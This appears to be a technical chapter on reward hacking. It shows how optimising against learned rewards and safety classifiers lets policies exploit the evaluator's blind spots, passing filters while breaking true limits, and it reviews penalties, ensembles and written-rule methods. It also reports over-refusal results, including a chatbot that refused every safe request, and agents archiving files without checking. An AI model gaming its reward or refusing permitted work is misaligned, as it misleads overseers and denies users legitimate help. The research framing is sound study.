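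Long tasks give a cost model more chances to make a mistake. If it judges each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it makes at least one mistake in 63% of 100-step tasks. Some violations also arise only from a combination of steps. An office assistant may open customer files and send emails as part of its ordinary work, but people would object if it opened a file and then emailed the contents to a stranger.

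## Optimisation against a learned reward or cost

Training the delivery robot against a learned reward leads it into unfamiliar situations, even if the estate, the residents and the deliveries stay the same. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, and a score can be high either because the behaviour is good or because the reward model overrates it. Large errors are most likely where people gave few labels. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data hardly covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

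### How training finds the overrated output

Developers usually train a language model on the learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$, measured by KL divergence:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(y)] - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

As Liu and colleagues explain, the penalty is there because a policy trained on the reward alone may exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that depends on its score:

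$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\kappa}.$$

A smaller $\kappa$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three outputs. The learned reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature, which the third output has a lot of. Gans works out what happens in the limit of strong optimisation, and the formula gives the probabilities at two intermediate strengths.

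| | Acceptability | Learned reward | Before training | $\kappa = 0.05$ | $\kappa = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 49% | 89.2% | 31.0% |
| Output 2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 49% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Output 3 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 5.4% | 69.0% |
| Average learned reward | | | 0.552 | 0.614 | 0.634 |
| Average acceptability | | | 0.743 | 0.857 | 0.555 |
| KL divergence | | | 0 | 0.47 | 2.30 |

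Moderate optimisation helps because it mostly replaces the second output with the first. Strong optimisation then replaces the first output with the third, which raises the learned reward by 0.02 but lowers acceptability below its original level. In the limit, the policy produces only the third output and acceptability is 0.4. The learned reward rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only that number would miss the fall in acceptability.

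An ordinary accuracy test would give little warning. The learned reward correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different outputs drawn from the original policy. It gets every pair with the third output wrong, but only about 4% of all pairs contain that output. More generally, a small average error limits the error on common outputs much more tightly than on rare ones. An average error of 0.01 over the original policy's outputs is compatible with an error of 10 on an output that appears once in a thousand samples. Training can make that output the usual one, so low error before training doesn't guarantee a good policy afterwards.

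### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They then fitted smaller reward models to most of these labels, optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

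They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the original policy, these curves fitted the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \ln d).$$

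Both curves rise and then fall, peaking at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha'/\beta' - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They found no comparably good curve for the learned reward itself.

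Random noise in the learned reward can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Choosing outputs with a high learned reward then selects partly for quality and partly for luck, and the expected true score rises by the fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

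of any rise in the learned reward. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The true score rises more slowly than the developer thinks, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to reward models failing on answers unlike their training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in every training pair, although beyond some length they stop improving.

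Larger reward models led to higher gold scores and a slower decline. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same data did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to overoptimise sooner. They tried only two sizes, and neither policy could manipulate the reward model deliberately, so they advise against extrapolating to much more capable systems.

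Using a gold model also makes the problem look simpler than it is. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, whereas people can prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a small model would predict the gold model's labels better than people's.

### What later experiments changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, also overoptimise. When GPT-4 judged quality, the curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The experiments also tested a correction for answer length, one of the best-known shortcuts. The correction changed how much quality the chatbot gained at a given KL divergence,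 but it did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Training can still exploit other overrated features after one has been corrected.

Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no method can improve on the original policy by more than

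$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that any given response is relevant to a new prompt. The best of $m$ normal draws exceeds the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$. $M$ comparisons can provide information about at most $2M$ responses, and a KL budget of $K$ is roughly enough to pick the best of $e^K$. Whichever number is smaller limits the gain, so the budget should grow with the logarithm of the data.

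Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 for the smallest reward model. $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse, but $\ln M$ fitted nearly as well for that model. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, this 500-fold increase in data raises it by only about 40%.

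The theorem explains why gains level off, but not why true quality falls. Its proof uses an ideal learned reward, equal to the expected true reward given the data, which on average does not overestimate any response. The advice to keep the KL budget in line with the data therefore rests partly on experiments like those of Gao and colleagues. The new experiments used best-of-$n$ and reweighted sampled responses, with labels from the gold model, so they involved neither human judgement nor policy training.

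### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty keeps the policy near its original behaviour, but how much this helps depends on the size of the reward model's rare errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential:

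$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0.$$

They prove that if errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed while true utility is light-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high learned reward at a KL divergence close to zero, with true utility no higher than before training. These heavy tails come from the reward model's mistakes, whereas the heavy-tailed costs discussed earlier come from runs that really are far worse than the rest.

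Such a policy almost always behaves normally but very rarely produces an output with an enormous error. In the table, the policy produces errors of size $t$ or more with probability $10/t$, which adds at least 10 to its average learned reward. The last two columns give the KL divergence when the original probability of such an error is $t^{-2}$ (heavy-tailed) and when it is $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed).

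| Error size $t$ | New probability | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the penalty for the extra 10 points shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger and rarer, while with a light tail it stays near 10. Training may not find these policies, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence will grow. A bounded or light-tailed reward function rules out such policies.

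Kwa and colleagues also prove that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty eventually raises true utility without bound. They checked for light tails in two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the scores they sampled looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would score as highly as possible. A chatbot that produced the best result 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so this exploit would not be worthwhile. These tests suggest light-tailed errors, but they measured the reward rather than the error, and both models are small and old by current standards.

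Independence is the less plausible condition, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. An unstated constraint makes the error depend on true utility almost by definition. If the reward model has learned nothing about flowers, every crossing has an error of +5 because true utility is 5 lower than the model predicts. The three-output example shows that such dependence can cause harm without heavy tails, since every error in it is smaller than 0.3. Light tails therefore rule out one way for a KL penalty to fail, but they give little reassurance about a constraint that the reward model has missed.

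### When the learned score is a limit

A separate cost model prevents the robot from trading a detected violation for speed, but it doesn't prevent violations that it scores as safe, and optimisation makes those more common. The model might, for example, mistake a newly sown strip of flowers on the estate for bare soil.

| Route | Minutes | True damage | True utility | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
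| Paved path | 7 | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| Over the flower bed | 4 | 5 | −9 | 1 |
| Over the sown strip | 5 | 5 | −10 | 0 |

A robot rewarded only for speed crosses the bed when there is no limit on the learned cost. With a budget of 0, it crosses the strip instead, which is worse. Increasing the Lagrange multiplier doesn't change this, because it multiplies the learned cost of crossing the strip, which is zero.

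False alarms, such as those Pandit and colleagues traced to keywords, affect training differently. A policy that avoids them becomes less helpful but not more harmful. However, it could lower its cost by dropping the keywords and keeping the harmful content. Developers who correct only false alarms would leave the missed violations in place.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a system that draws $N$ answers, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. They call it "safety hacking" when the returned answer passes the safety model but breaks the true limit. Let $\psi$ be the probability that a single sample is unsafe, passes the filter, and has a higher reward than any safe answer could get. Then

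$$\Pr(\text{safety hacking}) \geq 1 - (1-\psi)^N.$$

If $\psi$ is 1%, the system returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500. Developers draw more samples to improve quality, but doing so makes the limit less effective.

High average accuracy does not prevent this failure either. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible outputs, in which the unsafe one has probability $\varepsilon$. The safety model's root-mean-square error is then at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and the reward model's can be arbitrarily small. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the safety model's error is at most 0.01, yet the system returns the unsafe output 95% of the time when it draws 30,000 samples. Few developers would draw that many for one request, but the theory assumes independent samples, and in reinforcement learning earlier scores influence later samples.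 Wachi and colleagues suggest that this feedback may amplify errors more strongly, though they have not tested this.

The best-of-$N$ experiment used 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3, a publicly available safety classifier, filtered the answers, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark judged which ones were unsafe. The table shows how often the system returned an unsafe answer, excluding cases where the filter rejected every candidate. Beaver and Skywork are two reward models applied to the same answers.

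| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 256 samples | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| of which: no safe answer had passed | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| of which: an unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The answers and the filter were the same in both columns, so the difference must come from how the reward models ranked the answers that passed. Beaver, the reward model from Safe RLHF, was trained only on helpfulness rankings, which may be why it often ranked a harmful answer highly if it complied with the request. If so, the experiment shows a drawback of separating help from harm. When the cost model misses a violation, a reward model that doesn't account for harm provides no protection, whereas one that has partly learned to penalise harm can still rank the violation low. Developers could keep the separate limit and also choose a reward model that gives harmful answers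 lower scores.

These figures measure disagreement between two classifiers, and HarmBench's classifier can also be wrong. They cover only the selection of answers, and there is less evidence about training. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) presents chatbots that gave harmful answers to jailbreak prompts after training with reward models fitted to noisy labels. It attributes this to the reward models having learned mistaken labels and scored harmful answers highly. A chatbot trained with the paper's own method, which discards labels that look like outliers, refused the same prompts. These selected examples show that the failure occurs but not how often. Discarding outliers could also remove a real constraint if only a few people noticed the violation and objected to it.

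### Keeping the policy close to earlier behaviour

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, which only made training settle sooner. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Either way, developers have to know where to stop, and they can't work that out from the learned reward because it is still rising when the gold score peaks. They need some human judgements of the current policy that aren't used to train the reward model.

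KL divergence is also a loose restriction on rare violations. If the original policy violates a limit with probability $\varepsilon$ and the trained one with probability $v$, their KL divergence must be at least

$$v \ln\frac{v}{\varepsilon} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, a KL divergence of 1 is compatible with violations in 22% of outputs, and a divergence of 6 with violations in 91%. The budget restricts only the size of a change, whether that change breaks the limit or improves the answers.

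For systems that take many steps, the choice of what to penalise also matters. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues showed that a KL penalty on action probabilities can be ineffective, and proposed penalising changes in how often the policy visits each state. Suppose a delivery has 100 steps and the robot changes its behaviour only at one fork, where its probability of turning towards the flower bed rises from 1% to 99%. Averaged over all the steps, the KL divergence between its new and old action probabilities is 0.05. If the stretch after the fork takes 20 steps on either route, the divergence between its new and old state-visit frequencies is 0.90, because the robot now spends about a fifth of its time somewhere it almost never went before. Kwa and colleagues note that their result for heavy-tailed errors also applies to a penalty on state visits, as long as it uses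 KL divergence.

Wachi and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence instead:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1.$$

Dividing by the original probability makes it expensive to turn a rare output into a common one. In the three-output example, KL divergence is about 5 times higher under strong optimisation than under moderate optimisation, whereas chi-squared divergence is 30 times higher (23.0 against 0.78). If a share $b$ of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe, and $\pi_0$ is the original policy restricted to such answers, then the unsafe share after selection is at most

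$$b + \sqrt{\chi^2\, b\,(1-b)}.$$

With $b = 1\%$ and a divergence of 1, the maximum is 11%, however many samples the system draws. In the experiment, a selection rule based on this penalty kept the rate of unsafe answers closer to its starting level with Beaver. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers more often than plain best-of-$N$ did (8.7% versus 6.8%), because it weakened a ranking that favoured safe answers.

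All these penalties use earlier behaviour as the standard. They work best for a limit that the original policy already satisfies, and they discourage improvements that need new behaviour. If the robot originally crossed the flowers on a third of its trips, a policy kept close to the original would continue to damage them.

### Using several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, for example from different random starting points. Developers can score each output by the lowest reward any model gives it, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. This resembles worst-case planning over several plausible rewards, except that the candidate rewards come from repeated training. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles can mitigate overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues state in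 their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models has a 30% chance of overrating some rare output. If their errors are independent, all three overrate it only 2.7% of the time, and otherwise the lowest score can serve as a warning. If they always make the same error, the rate stays at 30%. Missing constraints tend to produce shared errors. When no comparison shows a trip over the flowers, any disagreement among the models about crossing them comes from chance differences in training. The models can also agree on a wrong answer, for instance if they have all learned that quick trips are good. Ensembles are therefore better at finding errors caused by too little data than errors caused by a feature that all the models lack or that misled them all.

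### Collecting fresh labels during training

Collecting new labels during training addresses the shift itself, because people judge the policy's current behaviour. In the three-output example, 4% of pairs drawn from the original policy include the overrated output. This rises to 11% after moderate optimisation, when average acceptability is still above its starting level, and to 90% after strong optimisation. A developer who collects new labels at the moderate stage is therefore more likely to find the error than before training, and can correct it before it does much harm.

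Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds of training each cover a distance of $d/k$, and a new reward model follows the same curve in each round, the total gold score is

$$R(d) = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha' - \beta' \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \ln d + \beta' \ln k).$$

Relabelling therefore adds $\beta' d \ln k$ at any given distance. The formula also implies that with $k$ rounds the policy can go $k$ times as far before its score peaks, and that the peak is $k$ times as high. This can't hold for many rounds, because answers can't keep improving at a constant rate. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, and they did not test it. Relabelling doesn't change the $\alpha'$ term, so it doesn't remove the part of the gap that comes from ordinary noise in the reward.

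Two experiments described earlier give more direct support for fresh labels. The Pong agent of Christiano and colleagues and the simulated robot of Li and colleagues both did better with labels on their current behaviour. In both cases, a program could easily supply correct labels. People, however, can miss a violation, and if they reward an answer that only looks safe, each new round of labels strengthens the mistake. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other in this way until they share blind spots.

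Relabelling also requires the policy to produce, or at least propose, a violation before anyone can object to it. That is acceptable for a draft answer that only a rater will read or a robot in a simulator. On the actual estate, the residents would discover the cost model's mistake only after the robot had left tracks across the sown strip.

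## Written rules and what language models already know

A cost model that has learned about flowers only from labelled trips can mistake a newly sown strip for bare soil. A language model's training text, by contrast, includes gardening advice and complaints about neighbours, so it can probably state, if prompted, that people don't want wheels on ground they have just sown. The residents' comparisons may then only need to elicit this limit, which means getting the system to apply something it has already learned, rather than teach it.

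For this to work, the system has to answer correctly when asked about the limit, recognize without being asked that the limit applies to the case at hand, and act on that. A robot could correctly answer that people protect seedlings and still drive over some, either because it didn't detect them or because its reward for speed outweighed protecting them.

### Knowing a limit and breaking it

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI give evidence that a model can recognise violations that it also commits. They fine-tuned a language model on helpful conversations only. Given written descriptions and a few examples of what to look for, it was 94% accurate at judging statements about chatbot answers, such as whether an answer criticises the user. They also trained a chatbot of this kind further for helpfulness, without unsafe requests in the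 data. It then answered 790 unsafe requests from a public collection of chats, and 31% of its answers contained disallowed content. A model of this kind could recognise such content when a prompt described it, but nothing in the training rewarded the chatbot for leaving it out.

The same experiments offer some support for elicitation. In a smaller model, the further training for helpfulness reduced unsafe answers, although the data had nothing to do with safety. Mu and colleagues suggest that the training encouraged politeness, which may correlate with safety.

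### Requests that leave the limits out

An ordinary request tests all three abilities at once. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) contains 205 simulated phone tasks, each a simple request with requirements that the user doesn't mention.

| Category | Scenarios | Example request | Unstated requirement | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment | Let emergency contacts through | 51.4% |
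| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Keep active projects and files without a backup | 50.0% |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward an email thread to a new vendor | Take out internal comments about pricing | 47.8% |
| Accessibility | 33 | Set up video calls, for a user with poor sight | Use larger type, high contrast and voice guidance | 48.5% |

The requirements about deletion and privacy are limits on behaviour. Many of the others require the model to give extra help, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model broke a limit.

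Each scenario is a text file that lists a few apps or settings, their current state, the actions the agent can take, some hidden rules about how the phone behaves, and the conditions for passing. The agent sees the request and the apps but not the hidden rules or the conditions. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulates the phone by checking whether each action is possible, updating the state and reporting the result. The agent has 50 steps and cannot ask the user anything. A third model, GPT-5.2, compares the agent's actions and the final state with the conditions, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. One condition might be that the agent checked for a backup before deleting any file.

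The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5%, and the best open-weight model passed 27.3%. The margin of error is about 7 points for the leading models, so their order is uncertain. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the individual conditions on average. If it had met each of four conditions independently at that rate, it would have passed only 28% of scenarios. So its failures were concentrated in certain scenarios, as one would expect if it sometimes missed the hidden point altogether. Giving models more time to reason raised the pass rate by at most about 1.5 points.

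Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 runs in which a model met some of the conditions and could have found the information it needed to meet the rest. The models often didn't look for it. When a user asked to archive old documents, 68% of the agents archived them without checking a status field that marked some as awaiting legal review. These agents might well have left those files alone if they had seen the field. An agent may therefore have to search for the facts that make a limit apply, and a user who doesn't mention the limit does not prompt it to look.

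The pass rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter made scenarios harder until a leading model failed. They kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. They also tested some of the models they had used for this selection, which probably lowered those models' scores relative to the others. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter work at Labelbox, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that more labelled data might fix. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may score higher.

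### Spotting a violation in someone else's run

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice violations, separately from how they act themselves, by asking them to audit records of what other agents did. The 596 records average 24 steps, and none includes an attack on the agent or a harmful request. In a typical violation, an agent submits a money transfer without confirming the account and the amount. The auditing prompt describes five kinds of violation, so a model only has to recognise where a limit applies, not think of the limit itself.

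The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. Missed violations and false alarms both lower the score. A model gets credit for finding a risky step if its answer is within three steps of the right one.

| Task | Best model | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a finished run is unsafe | 80 | 91 |
| Find the risky steps and name which of 5 kinds they are | 46 | 82 |
| Find the risky steps and name which of 12 kinds they are | 38 | 73 |
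| Judge whether an unfinished run is unsafe | 64 | not tested |

In the last task, the record of each unsafe run stops just after the first risky action, when a warning might still prevent further harm. The best models judged about two thirds of the unfinished runs correctly, compared with half for guessing, and they tended to call unsafe runs safe. Perhaps models recognise many violations from their later consequences, but the finished and unfinished sets contain different proportions of safe runs, which makes the scores harder to compare.

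Most of the records are synthetic. A model inserted errors into safe runs, and people then checked the errors. Some violations, such as misreporting a hotel price, have little to do with unstated limits. The test involves no live decisions, so it can't show whether a model would notice the same mistake while making it.

### Turning choices into written principles

A reward model that has learned a limit from comparisons stores it only as numbers in a neural network. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that attempts to turn such comparisons into sentences. It reverses constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers train a model on its judgements.

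The input is a set of paired answers with people's choices, and the output is a short list of principles, such as "select the more polite output". The aim is to find the list $c$ that solves

$$\max_c\; \text{agreement}\left(p_{\text{people}},\, p_M(c)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \leq n,$$

where $p_{\text{people}}$ are the original choices, $p_M(c)$ are the choices that a language model $M$ makes when it follows the list, and $n$ is the maximum number of principles. A language model first proposes principles that could explain each choice. The method groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group at random, and has a model apply each remaining principle to all the pairs. It discards principles that predict people's choices badly and ranks the rest by the number of correct predictions minus the number of incorrect ones.

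Findeis and colleagues extracted principles from 65 human choices and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with people about as often with the principles as without them. The model could already predict what people would prefer, so this test couldn't show whether the principles captured anything. The researchers therefore reversed all the choices and repeated the process. GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices rose from 27% without principles to 66% with them, so the principles did carry information. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same lists, did no better than chance, so a written principle has little effect if the model reading it can't override its default preferences.

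The main advantage of a written list is that people can check it. In two large public data sets, the principle of selecting the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 57% to 58% of the choices to which it applied. A developer who finds this line in a constitution can delete it. Findeis and colleagues accept that several lists may fit the same data. In the delivery robot example, the flower beds always have red fences, so "avoid red fences" and "avoid flower beds" explain the residents' choices equally well. But anyone on the estate who read "avoid red fences" would see the mistake, whereas they could not see it in a reward model's weights.

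The method is less suited to limits that rarely apply. By default, it drops any principle that is relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. If 50 of 1,000 pairs involve flowers, it will discard a principle about flowers even if that principle is right every time. Lowering the threshold may not be enough, because the method scores each principle by its correct predictions minus its incorrect ones. The flower principle scores 50, while a principle about style that applies to 800 pairs and is right 55% of the time scores 440 − 360 = 80. A short list could therefore include the style principle and leave out the flower principle. The developer can allow a longer list, but would have no reason to without suspecting that something is missing.

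### A natural-language constraint that is a table of numbers

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, learn constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour. In their experiment, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid of rooms and receives its position as a sentence. The examples are runs that reach the goal safely and runs that enter a danger zone. The method produces a table estimating the probability of violation for each action in each room, rather than the written rule the title suggests. The agent then maximises its reward minus half the estimated probability.

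Training pushes the estimate towards 0 for every step of a good run and towards 1 for every step of a bad one. A harmless step that occurs in 30 good runs and 10 bad ones therefore ends up near 0.25. This may explain why some safe actions had raised scores in the learned table.

Chua and colleagues added a second danger zone partway through training. The table below shows the results before and after this change. DistilBERT is a small language model that they fine-tuned for the same task.

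| Agent and constraint | Violations per run | Runs that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, none | 1.76, then 2.59 | 16%, then 19% |
| Simple agent, learned | 0.83, then 1.52 | 21%, then 23% |
| Simple agent, hand-coded | 1.10, then 1.86 | 21%, then 21% |
| DistilBERT, none | 1.34, then 2.18 | 30%, then 29% |
| DistilBERT, learned | 0, then 0 | 20%, then 20% |
| DistilBERT, hand-coded | 0.08, then 0.04 | 90%, then 90% |

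With the learned constraint, DistilBERT had no violations but reached the goal in only a fifth of runs. An agent that never left the first room would also have had no violations. With the hand-coded constraint, it reached the goal in 90% of runs and violations were very rare. Chua and colleagues also supplied new good and bad runs after the change, which required someone to already know where the new danger was. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent can relearn a constraint, but not whether a constraint learned from one danger extends to another.

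### Scoring answers against written rules

Mu and colleagues start from text. The people responsible for a chatbot first agree on a detailed policy for which requests it should refuse and how. The researchers break this policy down into short yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer. These probabilities become part of the reward:

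$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_{i} w_i\, \phi_i(p,c).$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $c$ is the answer, $R_{\text{helpful}}$ is a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and $\phi_i$ is mostly the grader's probability for statement $i$. To fit the weights $w_i$, the researchers generate four answers per prompt, use the policy to rank them, and minimise the average of

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(p, c_{\text{worse}}) - R_{\text{total}}(p, c_{\text{better}})\right).$$

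This loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 3 points and a polite refusal 1 point. A weight of −3 on "contains disallowed content" is then just enough to make the loss zero. But if the harmful answer to another request scores 5 points more than the refusal, it still wins by 2 with the same weight. Training therefore turns a rule that people wrote as a limit into a penalty.

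Mu and colleagues compared three chatbots. One was trained only to be helpful, another was also trained on safety labels from people who had spent months on similar work, and a third was also trained with the written rules. The rule-based method needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which the researchers used to improve the grader's prompts.

| Training | Answers to unsafe requests without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Combined F1 score |
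|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 69.3% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 99.8% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Written rules | 96.0% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The first column comes from the 790 unsafe requests. The other two come from a separate human evaluation, in which most requests were safe.

The headline result is an F1 score, which is a poor guide to whether a limit holds. The chatbot trained with written rules scored best, but the one with no safety training also beat the one trained on human labels. F1 gives equal weight to needless refusals and unsafe answers, and most requests in the sample were safe. On the unsafe requests alone, the chatbot trained on human labels gave unsafe answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 4% for the one trained with written rules. The advantage of the rules was that the chatbot refused far fewer safe requests.

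The remaining violations may be due to penalties that were too small rather than to the wording of the rules. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand and multiplied them by ten, a smaller chatbot became about as safe as one trained on human labels and still refused fewer safe requests.

The first chatbot trained on the human labels refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe prompts in the comparisons included a refusal among the bad answers, so the reward model had not learned that refusing could be wrong. The researchers had to add examples of bad refusals by hand. With written rules, the grader marks down a needless refusal whenever the chatbot produces one, even if the original data contained none.

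Mu and colleagues note that their method works best for behaviour that is easy to judge. It also depends on people agreeing on the limits beforehand. If the policy doesn't mention a behaviour, the grader has no statement to check.

### A separate rubric for every request

One way to cover more ground is to have a language model write new criteria for each request. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for questions in medicine and science. A strong model receives a question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, including "pitfalls" to avoid. Another model judges which criteria a chatbot's answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

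$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to question $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9.

A rubric might have four essential criteria, three important ones, two optional ones and one pitfall, such as recommending a drug that is dangerous for the patient, for a total weight of 7.6. An answer that recommends the drug but meets every other criterion scores 6.7/7.6 = 0.88. A safe answer that misses two important points scores 6.2/7.6 = 0.82, so training would reward the dangerous answer more. An ordinary reward model would hide this trade-off, but with a rubric the developer can see it in the weights and correct it, for example by giving zero to any answer that falls into a serious pitfall.

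Gunjal and colleagues got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. They tested the trained chatbots on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The table shows the results for each source of reward on 1,000 of these conversations.

| Basis for the judge's score during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
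| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The third row is good evidence for elicitation. A model that wrote its own criteria, without an expert answer, produced two thirds of the largest gain in the table. Some of that gain may come from using a stronger model to write the rubrics than to judge the answers. The test also somewhat favours rubrics, because it too scores answers against written criteria.

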